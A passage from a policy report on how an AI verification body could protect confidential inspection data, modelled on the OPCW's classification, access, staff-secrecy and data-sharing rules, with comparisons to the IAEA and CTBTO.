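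The argument in War on the Rocks that more monitoring exposes more secrets comes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who use it to explain why arms control is rare. The problem is greatest where permitted and forbidden work share a building. A large data centre might serve academic research, commercial products and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking its training runs could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

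The chip cap suggests that data minimisation can help because some checks add more assurance than others for the confidential information they reveal. By opening 90 servers instead of 60, the inspector raises her chance of catching the company from about 96% to more than 99%, and she learns hardly anything new about its business. Older treaties also used evidence, such as size and weight, that could rule out a violation while revealing little else. According to Greco, a host under the US–Soviet missile treaty could have a covered object measured or weighed to show that it was not a banned missile. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe let hosts refuse access to containers that measured less than two metres in any dimension.

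The objection is much stronger for the large training site, because an inspector can't check whether a job was what the company claimed without learning something about it. Even dull information can become revealing as it accumulates. Daley points out that a series of summary reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival can combine the reports with satellite images or hiring records.

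One technical reply, described in a Lawfare article, is to use methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, while revealing only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this possible today, on a limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive. For extremely sensitive ones, it expects that governments or companies would first have to invest heavily in secure data centres. Even a perfect method would not stop a rival from drawing inferences from the results.

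Another reply is that some of the information is not very secret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already know the field's general technical measures, so sharing them would not change the balance between the countries. This argument, which is about information that companies would publish voluntarily, seems reasonable for industry-wide figures. It does not address the risk of revealing the location of a military's computing power or the details of one company's next model.

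In War on the Rocks, Daley proposes a design requirement he calls "filterability". The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they do not need. The inspected party should also be able to check what the inspecting body collected, kept and disclosed. The OPCW's practice of listing and copying whatever leaves a site is an old-fashioned version of this. Daley wants designers to test how much information leaks when someone asks many questions or combines several sources. He cites recent work that reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

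Filtering information at the site matters even more if the inspecting body will not filter it later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose challenge inspections follow the CWC's, but the treaty's technical body would have to give the United States and China all the information it received or produced. A developer could therefore keep a secret from those two governments only by keeping it from the inspectors.

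*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that legal and commercial obstacles could also stop a scheme that works technically. The evidence so far favours starting with rules that need little data, particularly chip counts and the exclusion of small sites. Governments would have to accept that these rules measure the hazard only indirectly. A developer may find a way to train a more capable model with the same chips, or improve an existing model by giving it longer to work on each answer, without changing the inspector's count.

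## Classifying information and controlling access to it

Even a careful inspection leaves the OPCW with many confidential documents, in addition to the declarations states submit every year. The Secretariat must decide separately how strictly to protect each document and who may read it.

### Three levels of sensitivity

The OPCW Policy on Confidentiality sorts confidential information by how much damage unauthorised disclosure would do. The levels differ little in who or what could be harmed: the treaty, member states, companies, government bodies and individual citizens.

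| Level | Damage from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be "prejudicial" to the treaty or to a victim's interests | General reports on verification results, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, general cost information, inspection plans and reports, facility agreements |
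| OPCW Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage to the treaty or its aims, to national security or to commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, site plans and photographs, detailed customer lists |

The table omits declarations because the Policy lists them as possible examples of all three levels. The government that files a declaration chooses its level. The prefix "OPCW" is there to prevent confusion with national markings.

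The Policy does not define "substantial" or "serious" damage, or set a sum of money for either. A document qualifies as Protected if a leak *may* cause substantial damage, but as Highly Protected only if a leak *would* cause serious damage. Read literally, these tests leave no obvious place for a document whose leak would probably do no harm but has a small chance of causing a disaster. A sensible official would no doubt classify it as Highly Protected anyway.

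Information below the lowest classification level is still not public. In guidance for governments, the OPCW (2008) explains that staff strictly control unclassified material from member states and release it only with the consent of the state that provided it.

### Who decides the level

The state that provides information decides its classification level and does not have to follow the examples in the Policy. The thiodiglycol company cannot set the level itself, so it has to persuade its government to choose the level it wants. If a government sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General or his delegate gives it a provisional level and promptly asks the government to confirm or change it. When Secretariat staff write a confidential document, the author proposes a level and the Director-General or his delegate makes the final decision.

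Inspectors often hear information that nobody has classified yet. If a plant manager explains a drop in yield during a tour, the inspector must treat the explanation as Highly Protected until the state says otherwise. This default helps governments that are worried about disclosure, because they get the strictest protection without having to request it.

Under OPCW rules, a document that draws on classified sources normally takes at least the highest classification among them. An analyst who combines a Protected inspection report with a Highly Protected customer list, for example, must mark her note Highly Protected. If the combined information is more sensitive than any of its parts, the document needs a higher classification than its sources. The analyst can mark each paragraph separately or put the sensitive material in an annex so that colleagues can use the rest more easily. Only the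 Director-General or the head of the Office of Confidentiality and Security can authorise a lower classification than that of the sources, and only as an exception.

A marking lasts indefinitely unless the state sets a time limit. Senior staff and other governments can ask for a lower classification if they have a clear operational need, but the Secretariat may not downgrade or declassify what a state has supplied without that state's written consent. This applies even to information that staff have copied into their own reports. Even declassified information needs separate approval before it can be released outside the OPCW and its member governments.

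These rules make it much easier to classify a document than to declassify it. The Policy encourages governments to review old markings, but a busy official may see little reason to recheck a fifteen-year-old declaration.

### Level and scope of access

A document's classification level determines how carefully staff must guard it, and the need-to-know principle determines who may read it. Rank alone does not give anyone access. For example, a junior analyst checking the mass balance of the thiodiglycol plant has a claim to that plant's file, but a senior inspector assigned to a plant in Brazil does not. Each job description at the Secretariat specifies what access the job requires. For Highly Protected material, staff also need written permission case by case.

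The need-to-know principle can also require disclosure. Under the OPCW Policy, every member state has an "unquestionable need to know" the information that assures it of the others' compliance with the treaty. If Britain marks its declaration Highly Protected, the Secretariat must still give other members the parts that the treaty entitles them to see. Otherwise a government could hide its declared activities from its rivals by choosing the highest classification level.

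Whether someone has committed a breach can also depend on whether the recipient had a need to know. Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW’s Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties* describes two former officials who were found to have passed Highly Protected information about an investigation in Douma, Syria, to people who had no need to know it.

A file is much more likely to leak when many people can read it. According to the OPCW's yearly confidentiality report, *Informe del Director General* (2010), 164 headquarters staff were registered as having access to confidential information at the end of 2009. Suppose that all of them could open the same file, and that each independently had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 15%. With five readers it would be about 0.5%. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and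 stricter handling should lower it, but an organisation that adds readers freely can easily cancel out that reduction in risk.

### One declaration's path through the Secretariat

If Britain marked the thiodiglycol declaration Highly Protected, then under the OPCW's 2008 guidance a diplomat accredited to the OPCW would make an appointment with the Declarations Branch, which receives such documents, and show an identity card to two of its staff. They would take the declaration and sign a receipt. The guidance told governments not to use e-mail, post, couriers or ordinary fax, because the Secretariat could not guarantee that nobody had read the document on the way. The current Policy also provides for secure electronic transmission.

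The branch checks the marking and enters the declaration in a central register. From then on, the OPCW requires a record of everyone who has access to it, with the date and time. Anyone opening it on a computer must log on and off personally, so nobody can gain access in a colleague's name. For Highly Protected material, the Secretariat must also be able to tell at any moment who has it.

Under the OPCW Confidentiality Annex, the Secretariat must store information in a form that does not directly identify the site. The analyst's working file therefore uses a code instead of the company's name. This protects the company if somebody glimpses a page or finds a lost one. It works less well against a reader who knows the industry and could recognize the plant from its output, because only a few plants may make that much of a chemical such as thiodiglycol. The Policy requires coding only as far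 as effective verification permits, since someone has to know which plant to inspect.

If an analyst wants a second copy for a colleague, a senior staff member must give recorded consent, unless a standing order covers the case. The senior staff member may require someone to supervise the copying. Each copy gets a number, and the Secretariat records who receives it. Spare copies go back to a filing clerk, who files or destroys them and records this.

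The Secretariat keeps electronic copies on a classified network. It must separate users' files from one another, supervise repairs to the equipment, and log both access to the databases and changes to system settings. Staff regularly audit the records of who opened confidential files. These records can't stop an authorised reader from leaking a secret, but they may deter her, and they give an investigator a short list of people who opened the file. They would be less of a deterrent to hackers from a foreign intelligence service, who would worry less about being identified.

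When the OPCW no longer needs the declaration, staff must destroy it by a method approved for paper or for the particular storage device. The procedures must cover witnessing and recording the destruction, and reporting on highly classified material that came from states.

### Volumes and incidents

The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) notes in a single sentence that the Council considered the Director-General's confidentiality report for 2025. It lists no government statements on the subject, although dozens of delegations spoke about Syria and other disputes. Confidentiality seems to have become routine, or at least less urgent than the rest of the agenda.

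His report for 2009 contains detailed figures. They are old, and the volumes and the technology will have changed since, but the classification rules were largely the same. That year the OPCW received 985 documents from states in connection with verification:

| Level | Documents | Pages | Share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Protected | 146 | 8,441 | 44.4% |
| Protected | 95 | 4,188 | 22.0% |
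| Restricted | 155 | 3,491 | 18.4% |
| Unclassified | 589 | 2,884 | 15.2% |

Most pages were classified, even though most documents were not. Highly Protected documents averaged 58 pages, while unclassified ones averaged five. Governments may have used the top level for their most detailed files, or a few sensitive pages may have put many harmless ones at that level, but the figures don't show which. The Director-General thanked governments for classifying less in recent years and asked them to continue, because handling confidential documents takes considerable resources.

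Staff made 9,881 entries in the central register in 2009, up from 7,017 in 2005, partly because they had begun to register more kinds of material. They also finished an inventory of about 28,000 documents in the secure archive. They found data entry errors but accounted for every document.

The Secretariat recorded 54 incidents that year, and between 50 and 57 in each of the five years before. It counted 36 as confidentiality incidents. In 29 of these, a government sent confidential material by a route the rules did not allow, and three of the 29 involved information about a different state. Secretariat staff caused the other seven by not following procedure strictly. The remaining 18 incidents concerned physical security, mainly lost passes, lost property and four thefts of equipment.

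The OPCW concluded that none of the seven staff errors was a breach of confidentiality. It was judging its own employees, though a separate security audit in March 2009 also found that it was generally following recognised practices. A stable count of incidents is much better evidence against carelessness than against deliberate leaks, because an authorised reader who photographs a page at her desk leaves only a normal entry in the log.

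The governments' 29 mistakes are probably more useful to anyone designing a new body. A secure archive doesn't protect documents on their way to it or the copies that member states keep. Each year the Secretariat asks member states how they handle the information the OPCW sends them. By the end of 2009, 98 had answered, only one of them for the first time that year, and the Director-General complained that many still had not.

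### Classifying six pieces of AI material

An AI verification body could begin with the same damage test. Suppose its inspectors visit a data centre where a developer trains its most advanced model, and receive six items. One is a dangerous-capability score, which rates how much the model could help someone do something harmful, such as make a pathogen. The OPCW's tests and examples would suggest the levels below for the six items.

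| Material | Main harm from a leak | Level | What would change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site plan with power, cooling and guard posts | Helps a thief or saboteur | Highly Protected | Lower for an outline that anyone can see in satellite images |
| Chip inventory | Tells rivals how much computing power the developer has | Protected | Higher for a military site |
| Training log | Lets a rival copy the developer's methods | Highly Protected | Lower for a summary with only dates and total operations |
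| Sample of training data | Exposes personal information or the way the developer selects data | Highly Protected | Lower if the text is public and says little about the selection |
| Dangerous-capability score | Damages the developer and tells criminals which model to try | Highly Protected | Lower after the developer fixes the problem |
| Weights file | Gives the whole model away | Highly Protected | No classification if the developer has published the weights |

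Some of these choices are debatable. The chip inventory resembles the "less sensitive" commercial information that the OPCW would normally protect at the middle level. But a total for all of a country's data centres would interest an adversary much more, and the rule on combined documents would let the body classify that total at the top level.

The classification test needs two changes. It counts damage to nationals of member states, but training data can include medical details or private messages from people anywhere, so an AI body should count harm to anyone. The test should also account for small chances of very great harm. A leaked score or test transcript will usually cause no harm, so asking whether a leak "would cause serious damage" could miss these risks. The body could instead ask how bad the worst plausible result is and how likely it is, and use the top classification level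 if either the expected damage or the worst case is serious.

The OPCW's rule on derived documents would also cause problems. It would initially give a fingerprint of the weights file the same classification level as the file itself, although the fingerprint is far less sensitive. A one-line report that a model had failed its safety test would likewise start as Highly Protected if its author had relied on a transcript at that level. The body should agree with developers in advance on a list of outputs that may have a lower level, such as fingerprints and pass-or-fail results. Otherwise, it would have to ask for consent each time it wanted to use such an output, and a developer whose model had failed would have a strong reason to refuse.

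Some of this material does not need to stay secret indefinitely. A training log from 2026 may be worth little by 2030, when developers have moved on to other methods, so its confidentiality marking could expire after a few years unless the owner renews it. Working instructions for a weapon do not go out of date in the same way, so a transcript that contains them should stay secret indefinitely.

### Whether the top level is strict enough

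Five of the six items fall into the top classification level. The OPCW's handling rules would therefore treat the site plan and the model weights in much the same way, even though the developer could respond to a leaked site plan by moving a guard post but could not retrieve stolen weights.

The top classification level is probably strict enough for the dangerous-capability score. The score alone does not enable anyone to make a pathogen, and other governments may urgently need to learn that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. The OPCW's system decides how information is classified separately from who may see it, so an AI body using the same approach could guard the score closely and still send it to those governments. The transcripts behind the score may need stricter protection if they contain usable weapons advice or a working way around the model's safeguards, and a government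 can act on the score without reading them.

The Highly Protected rules suit model weights poorly. They still allow an official to copy a document with a senior colleague's consent, put it on the classified network and give it to someone else with a need to know. This is reasonable for a customer list that several analysts have to check. But each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal the entire model from, and numbering the copies would only help to trace a theft.

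A fourth level could prohibit the weights from leaving the developer's premises, which the third level only controls. The body would hold no copy, even an encrypted one. An inspector and a member of the developer's staff would have to start any test together, and only the kinds of results agreed in advance could leave the building. The treaty would have to exempt the weights from any duty to share information with member states, because under the OPCW's approach a classification can't override such a duty.

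OPCW inspectors already read some process diagrams at a plant and leave them there. A fourth classification level would make this arrangement compulsory for a few items, rather than negotiated at each site.

A separate classification level for model weights blurs the distinction between level and access, since it restricts who can hold the information as well as how they protect it. Three levels and a separate rule that weights must never leave the site would achieve the same result more tidily. But a distinct marking makes a misplaced file easier to recognize. Anyone who sees the marking on the inspection body's own network knows at once that something has gone wrong, without having to look up who had permission to copy the file.

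The more serious objection is that developers would want to put everything in the new level. In 2009, governments put 44% of their pages in the OPCW's top level, though analysts who needed those documents could still see them. The body would not be allowed to hold anything in the new level, so a developer that moved its training logs and chip inventories there could make much of the verification impossible without breaking the rules. The treaty should therefore list what belongs in the level, and developers should not be able to add to the list. A short list would cover unpublished weights, anything that could be used to reconstruct them, and transcripts containing usable weapons advice or a working way around safeguards.

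## Binding inspectors and other staff to secrecy

Markings and access logs protect a file only if the people allowed to read it keep its contents secret. The OPCW gives each employee secrecy duties that begin before they open their first confidential file and continue after they leave the organization.

### From recruitment to performance review

Suppose the OPCW recruits a chemist from a solvent company to analyse states' declarations. Her job description defines her access to confidential information. When she joins, she makes the declaration in the OPCW's *Staff Regulations and Interim Staff Rules*, promising to work with "loyalty, discretion and conscience" and to take no instructions from any government. If a government or company tries to make her break her obligations, she must promptly tell the Director-General.

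The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex requires the Secretariat to give a state at least 30 days' notice before an employee can read confidential files about that state's activities. The Policy on Confidentiality extends this requirement to later changes in an employee's duties. The Secretariat also keeps a register of the staff who regularly see each state's confidential files.

The notice gives Britain time to raise concerns, but the Annex does not let it veto an analyst. States have more power over inspectors. The OPCW's proposal of an inspector counts as the notice, and the CWC's Verification Annex gives a state 30 days to refuse the person. Britain could therefore stop the chemist from inspecting its factories, but the chemist might still see the reports about them.

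Staff must also sign a secrecy agreement. The OPCW has a standard text for this, according to *Technical Secretariat (Article VIII(D))* (2015), a chapter in its collected legal texts. Staff then receive training and regular reminders, including about the penalties for a leak. Under the OPCW Policy, they may not discuss confidential matters anywhere they cannot control who is listening, such as a hotel bar. OPCW (2008) guidance allows them to exchange confidential material only with a state's designated representatives, not with other government officials.

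A staff member's record of protecting information counts in her performance reviews. A first contract normally lasts no more than three years and renewal depends partly on performance, so a careless employee could lose her job without ever causing a serious leak. But someone who has sent a file to the wrong person may hesitate to report it if the report will count against her.

### Secrecy after leaving

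The chemist's secrecy agreement covers her employment and the five years after it. Paragraph 7 of the OPCW's Annex separately forbids staff to disclose confidential information "even after termination of their functions", with no end date. If she joins in January 2027 and leaves in January 2034, her agreement expires in January 2039, but paragraph 7 still forbids her to tell a competitor in 2040 what she read about the thiodiglycol plant.

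The difference matters mainly for enforcement. The agreement has her signature on it, and the OPCW Policy suggests reviewing it for possible use in court. The Annex is part of a treaty between states, so a court might need a national law or some other contract to enforce it against a private person.

The OPCW's staff regulations help fill this gap. They repeat the permanent duty and also forbid staff to use unpublished official information for "private advantage" at any time, or to publish anything based on it without the Director-General's written approval. A former employee could break the regulations without telling anyone a secret, for example by using secret information to choose her investments.

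The OPCW has many former employees because it offers no permanent contracts and normally limits service to seven years, though locally recruited support staff and linguists can stay longer. At the end of 2009, 164 headquarters staff had access to confidential information. If a group of that size turned over completely every seven years, about 23 people would leave each year. After 20 years there would be roughly 470 former employees, and about 350 of their secrecy agreements would have expired.

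The limit has other drawbacks too. In its coverage of the treaty's 2023 review conference, CBW Events, a website that reports on chemical and biological weapons meetings, wrote that members might reconsider the limit to make the OPCW more effective.

### Observers, laboratories and experts

Some people who see confidential information do not work for the Secretariat. In a challenge inspection, the government that requested it may send an observer, and the inspected state may agree to give that observer some access. The OPCW Policy makes the requesting government fully responsible for the observer. That government must have effective penalties for a leak, comparable to those for its own officials.

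On paper, the rule for observers is firmer than the rule for OPCW staff, because the penalties must exist in advance. But the government that must punish the observer is also the one most likely to benefit from what the observer learned. The arrangement is untested, since no challenge inspection has ever taken place.

The OPCW uses outside laboratories to analyse some samples and sometimes needs outside experts. The Director-General, or one senior official acting for him, must authorise their access to confidential information and limit it to the minimum the task requires. The Secretariat informs the state concerned. The secrecy agreement binds each person it names, so a laboratory director cannot sign for all the staff. If an expert wants a colleague's opinion, the colleague needs written authorisation too.

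### Immunity and criminal law

These duties are hard to enforce. Serving staff are immune from prosecution, and the Director-General may lift that immunity only for a serious breach that caused damage. Former staff may keep their immunity for things they did while employed. It probably would not cover a leak after they leave, but a prosecutor would still need a law that makes the leak a crime.

The OPCW itself can do little to punish a former employee. It can censure her in writing, refuse to rehire her or withdraw financial entitlements, but the seven-year limit on service usually rules out rehiring anyway. The Policy gives the OPCW's Provident Fund as an example of an entitlement, but the staff regulations now mention that fund under transitional measures, and current employees join the United Nations pension fund.

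The OPCW Policy relies on states to use their national criminal law to prosecute a staff member who has lost immunity, but it does not specify what the offence should be.

Some countries have their own criminal penalties for disclosure. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 makes it a crime to disclose information obtained under the Act or the Chemical Weapons Convention about a particular business, unless the business consents or an exception applies. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. This gives a company in Britain some protection against leaks by officials at its own national authority, but less against leaks by a foreign inspector in a third country, because criminal laws ordinarily apply only to acts on a state's own territory.

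An AI treaty could close much of this gap by requiring each member to criminalize such disclosures by its nationals anywhere in the world. Article VII of the CWC already does this for chemical weapons, requiring each member to extend its criminal law to nationals who do abroad what that convention forbids. A similar rule for leaks would not cover nationals of countries outside the treaty, so the AI body should avoid giving them access to its most sensitive files.

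Even with better laws, prosecutors could rarely prove where a rival got an idea. Secrecy duties probably work best against carelessness and gossip, which training and reminders can reduce. They are weaker against someone who sells a secret or believes that disclosing it is right. The two former officials in the Douma case, for example, were under the same duties as other staff.

### What AI inspectors would remember

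The OPCW's broad definition of information also covers what an inspector remembers. She can hand back a notebook, but not a memory.

Binding inspectors to secrecy matters more for secrets they can remember. No inspector could memorise model weights, since 100 billion of them would take more than 3,000 years at one a second. Training methods can be much easier to remember. From a training log, an inspector might learn that a developer got better results by saving its best mathematical examples for the last weeks of training, or that an expensive technique had failed. She could explain either finding in one sentence, and a rival could use the information without seeing a file.

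Knowledge of failures is perhaps the hardest to control. Suppose the inspector later joins a rival whose engineers propose the technique she knows failed. She can keep quiet while they waste several months, or advise against it without giving her reason. If she advises against it, no document changes hands, and she may sincerely think she is using her general judgement. The OPCW's ban on private advantage would arguably cover such advice, but a breach would be very difficult to prove.

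Such moves would probably be common. Few people can spot a problem in a training log, and many of those who can will have learned how at a leading developer. When they leave the inspection body, the same developers will be their most obvious employers. A seven-year limit would make such moves more frequent.

An AI body would also need stricter rules on financial interests than the OPCW's. OPCW staff must disclose an interest in a business that they deal with officially, but ordinary shares do not count unless they amount to "substantial control". AI developers often pay employees partly in shares. An inspector who kept 0.001% of a former employer worth $500 billion would hold shares worth $5 million but have no control over the company. An AI body should either require its inspectors to sell such shares or avoid assigning them to work involving that company or its competitors.

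The secrecy agreement's five-year term also suits AI poorly, because some secrets go out of date sooner and others stay dangerous for much longer. An agreement that lasts as long as the information stays classified would be simpler.

### Limiting what each person learns

The AI body can't make inspectors forget secrets, so it has to limit either what they learn or where they work next. Each measure below would make some secrets safer but would also make it harder to use scarce experts well.

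| Measure | How it works | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | Former inspectors wait before joining a developer | Fewer specialists apply, and those who do lose practice while they wait |
| Split team | Each inspector sees only part of the records | Nobody may notice that two parts contradict each other |
| Supervised tool | Inspectors question the records through software that limits the answers | They cannot freely pursue an unexpected lead |
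| Automated check | An agreed program reads the records and reports a result | The program finds only the problems its designers expected |

A cooling-off period, during which former staff could not work in industry, would be an addition to the OPCW model. The OPCW's staff rules require approval for outside jobs during employment, but none of their headings concerns jobs afterwards. If an AI body had 30 specialists who each stayed three years and then waited two, ten would leave every year and 20 would be waiting at any time. The body would be keeping 50 specialists out of industry to have 30 at work. If they each stayed ten years, only six would be waiting. An AI body should therefore offer long careers, although it would then have to work harder to keep its staff's skills current.

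It should also pay people while they wait, preferably by keeping them on staff without access to new secrets. Many developers are in California, whose law generally voids agreements not to work for a competitor, so an unpaid former inspector might ignore the restriction. A two-year delay would make most training methods less valuable, but it wouldn't reduce the risk from dangerous knowledge that stays useful.

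Splitting the team protects a secret that depends on several pieces of information. One inspector could examine computing power while another examined the training data, so that neither learned the whole recipe. But this may also divide the evidence of cheating. If one inspector reads that a training run occupied 10,000 chips for 30 days, and another sees that the building drew full power for 45 days, neither has much reason for suspicion. Someone has to compare the figures. That person will know more than the other inspectors, but can work from totals without seeing the training methods.

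A supervised software tool could show an inspector the number of operations on each day of a run while hiding the settings the developer chose. This is stricter than the OPCW's practice of having inspectors read sensitive diagrams at the plant and leave them there, since those inspectors still see what the diagrams contain. However, a developer that supervises the tool also sees the inspector's questions and may work out what has made her suspicious. The developer could also alter the software to hide a violation, so the inspection body would need its own specialists to examine the code.

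An automated check could compare the run log with the power records and report only whether they differed by more than, say, 5%, so no inspector would read either. The people who design the check need to understand AI training very well, but they don't need to see any company's secrets, so they could return to working for a developer without a cooling-off period. This may be the best use of experts who would never accept one. But a developer that knows how the check works can prepare records that pass it, and a person still has to investigate any records that fail.

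The body could combine these measures by running automated checks on every site and giving inspectors a supervised tool when a check fails. If doubts remained, only a few long-serving staff who had accepted a cooling-off period would read the full records. Most employees would then have little secret information to leak. But the hardest cases would depend on the judgement of very few people, who could not explain their reasons to the other governments without revealing the secrets they had read.

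## Sharing inspection data with member states and the public

An inspection body that keeps all its evidence secret can only ask other governments to trust its verdicts, and the value of a finding of compliance depends on how good the inspectors are. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating, and the body then finds the rival compliant. If inspectors catch nine cheats out of ten and never accuse anyone falsely, the government can lower its estimate to about 2%. If they catch only two out of ten, it should still think there is a 17% chance. A government that has seen none of the evidence can't tell how good the inspectors are, and a suspicious one will assume they miss most cheats.

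OPCW rules therefore treat dissemination and release differently. Dissemination means sharing information with member governments and people authorised to help carry out the treaty. Release means sharing it with anyone else, such as a journalist, another international organisation or a government outside the treaty.

### What OPCW members receive

Under the OPCW Policy, the Secretariat sends each member state the other members' declarations and the general verification reports without seeking internal approval each time, so officials have little chance to hold back an awkward document. The Secretariat records how many copies it makes of documents at the two higher classification levels and who receives them.

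Other information requires more approval:

| Information | Who may receive it | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and general verification reports | Every member | Nobody, case by case |
| Confidential details for a particular purpose, such as settling a dispute | The member that needs them | The Director-General or one delegated official, with the agreement of the state concerned |
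| General information about how the treaty is working | The public | The Director-General, within a list approved by the Conference |
| Unclassified information about one state | The public | That state |
| Confidential information about one state | An outside body that needs it | That state; otherwise the Executive Council or the Conference |

Member states can check some declarations themselves. If Britain declares that it exported 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol to Brazil, and Brazil declares that it imported 25, any government with both declarations can see that 15 tonnes are missing. But it cannot repeat the inspectors' mass balance for the British plant, because the batch records stay at the plant. The OPCW Confidentiality Annex does not list reports on individual inspections among the data that members routinely receive, and it lets staff make such a report less sensitive before sending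 it beyond the Secretariat and the inspected state.

A government that doubts the British figures can ask for more information under the treaty's clarification procedure. But Britain would normally have to agree to what the other government sees, so the state under suspicion has some control over the evidence. Britain's duty to demonstrate compliance limits that control, though the two governments may disagree about how much.

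### Releasing confidential information

The most important reason to release a confidential file is probably to refer a suspected violation to the UN Security Council. The Director-General drafts a proposal, removes what the recipient does not need and confirms that the recipient can protect the rest. He can also attach conditions, such as letting diplomats see a document only on a screen during a meeting or requiring them to return it by a certain date.

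The OPCW's Policy is unclear about what happens if the state concerned refuses consent. One paragraph requires the Director-General to obtain the state's written consent. Another lets the Council or the Conference decide when there is no consent, and a state may not withhold consent to avoid its obligations. The sensible reading is that the Council can override a refusal, since otherwise a violator could keep the evidence from the Security Council. An AI treaty should explicitly allow a refusal to be overridden.

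### What receiving governments must do

Sending a declaration to every member greatly increases the number of people who could leak it. One country's declaration may go to 192 other governments. If five officials in each government could read it, and each official had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a year (the invented figure from the earlier example), the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 62%.

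Receiving governments must protect OPCW information according to its classification. The OPCW generally expects them to protect it at least as well as their own comparable secrets. This lets officials use familiar procedures, but a government that protects its own secrets poorly may do the same with other states' secrets.

The check on this duty is weak. If the OPCW asks, a government must explain how it handles the information, and its reply should at least confirm that its handling meets the standard. The Policy does not provide for anyone to visit the ministry to check the reply. By the end of 2009, only 98 governments had answered the question.

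The OPCW also cannot stop sending declarations to a careless government, because every member has an unconditional right to them. An AI body could instead let such a government read sensitive files only at the body's headquarters until it passed an outside audit. This would preserve the government's right to the information without giving it copies that it could lose.

The best-known OPCW leak, in the Douma case, came from former OPCW officials rather than a member government. But a government that leaks deliberately has good reason to hide its role.

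### The IAEA's restricted reports

The IAEA shares much less with its members. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), the model text for its nuclear inspection agreements, forbids it to pass what it learns to any state. The main exception is the 35-government Board of Governors, which may receive specific information as far as the IAEA's work requires. The IAEA may publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors only if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

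Each year the Director General gives the Board a report on how inspections went. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) discloses, for example, that the staff could no longer conclude, as they had before, that all nuclear material in one state remained in peaceful use. Board members can question the staff about such a change, but they do not have the inspectors' records and cannot redo the analysis.

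Member states have sometimes struggled even to understand the IAEA's method. In September 2013 they asked the agency to clarify how it planned and evaluated inspections for a state as a whole. The answer took a year of consultations and a second report, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained in FDD (2017) that readers still could not easily tell how the problems described in the IAEA's annual reports affected the overall conclusions. The foundation accepted that the IAEA must protect confidential information, but thought the agency could explain this link without disclosing any.

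The public gets a shorter account. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of those states. The other 15 had an old, simplified agreement that gave inspectors too little information, and IAEA (2025) states that it can no longer draw conclusions for such states. This disclosure is useful even to someone who cannot check the other 175 conclusions, because it shows that the IAEA does not treat missing evidence as a sign of compliance.

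The Board's reports have leaked repeatedly. The website Arms Control Law has posted the IAEA's reports for 2014, 2015, 2018 and 2019, the last of which is marked "Restricted Distribution". The markings suggest that nobody authorised this, although a marking can stay on a document after its release. The reports are summaries for diplomats, so their appearance online does not show that the IAEA lost any company's secrets, but it does show that a document sent to 35 governments is hard to keep private.

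A state that disagrees with the IAEA can ask the Board to consider the question and can take part in the discussion. It can also take many disputes to arbitration, but the 1972 model safeguards agreement excludes the most serious one, a dispute over a Board finding that the IAEA cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. The state therefore cannot appeal such a finding to an independent body.

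### The test ban organisation's shared data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna gives its members almost all the data it collects. Its treaty has not entered into force, but a preparatory commission already runs more than 300 facilities that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data belong to the members, which receive both the raw readings and the staff's analysis. Computers send out lists of possible events one, four and six hours after they occur, and analysts issue a corrected bulletin within two days. Each government then judges for itself whether there was a nuclear test.

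The treaty text in CTBTO (2023) also gives members a right to the techniques the staff use to analyse the data. If a government thinks the staff have mistaken an explosion for an earthquake, it can repeat the analysis with different assumptions and compare the result with its own instruments. Once the treaty is in force, the government could also demand that the suspected state provide an explanation within 48 hours, and use the shared data to support a request for an inspection.

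Few governments employ enough seismologists to do this. The treaty has 187 signatories, and CTBTO (2026) describes training and technical help meant to let all of them use the data. The CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* began only in 2022, so unequal expertise was still a problem more than two decades after the treaty opened for signature.

Wide access has also produced leaks. In March 2011, after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, an anonymous diplomat described readings from a monitoring station in California to the Associated Press (2011). The radiation was about a billionth of a dangerous level. Butler's *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out* reported that the CTBTO had no mandate to publish its data, but that Austria planned to release summaries itself. The CTBTO began sharing data with the IAEA and the World Health Organization after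 they asked for it. The leak probably served the public, and it suggests that release rules should cover emergencies in advance.

Outside scientists can now use the data under contract. The CTBTO lets them publish their results but not the raw readings.

Sharing data freely helps less if the state under suspicion controls the instruments, and each monitoring station belongs to its host state. After a deadly explosion near the Russian village of Nyonoksa in 2019, a Russian deputy foreign minister described handing over data from his country's stations as voluntary, and a CTBTO spokesperson told ABC News that sharing was "not binding". The other members could still see that data were missing, which they might not have noticed from a summary alone.

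The CTBTO can be this open partly because a recording of an earthquake reveals little about a factory. Its treaty has stricter rules for on-site inspections, where members' right to information is limited by the need to protect what inspectors learn about civil and military sites. A chemical or AI inspection body that was as open as the CTBTO would expose many more secrets.

### Data, findings or a verdict

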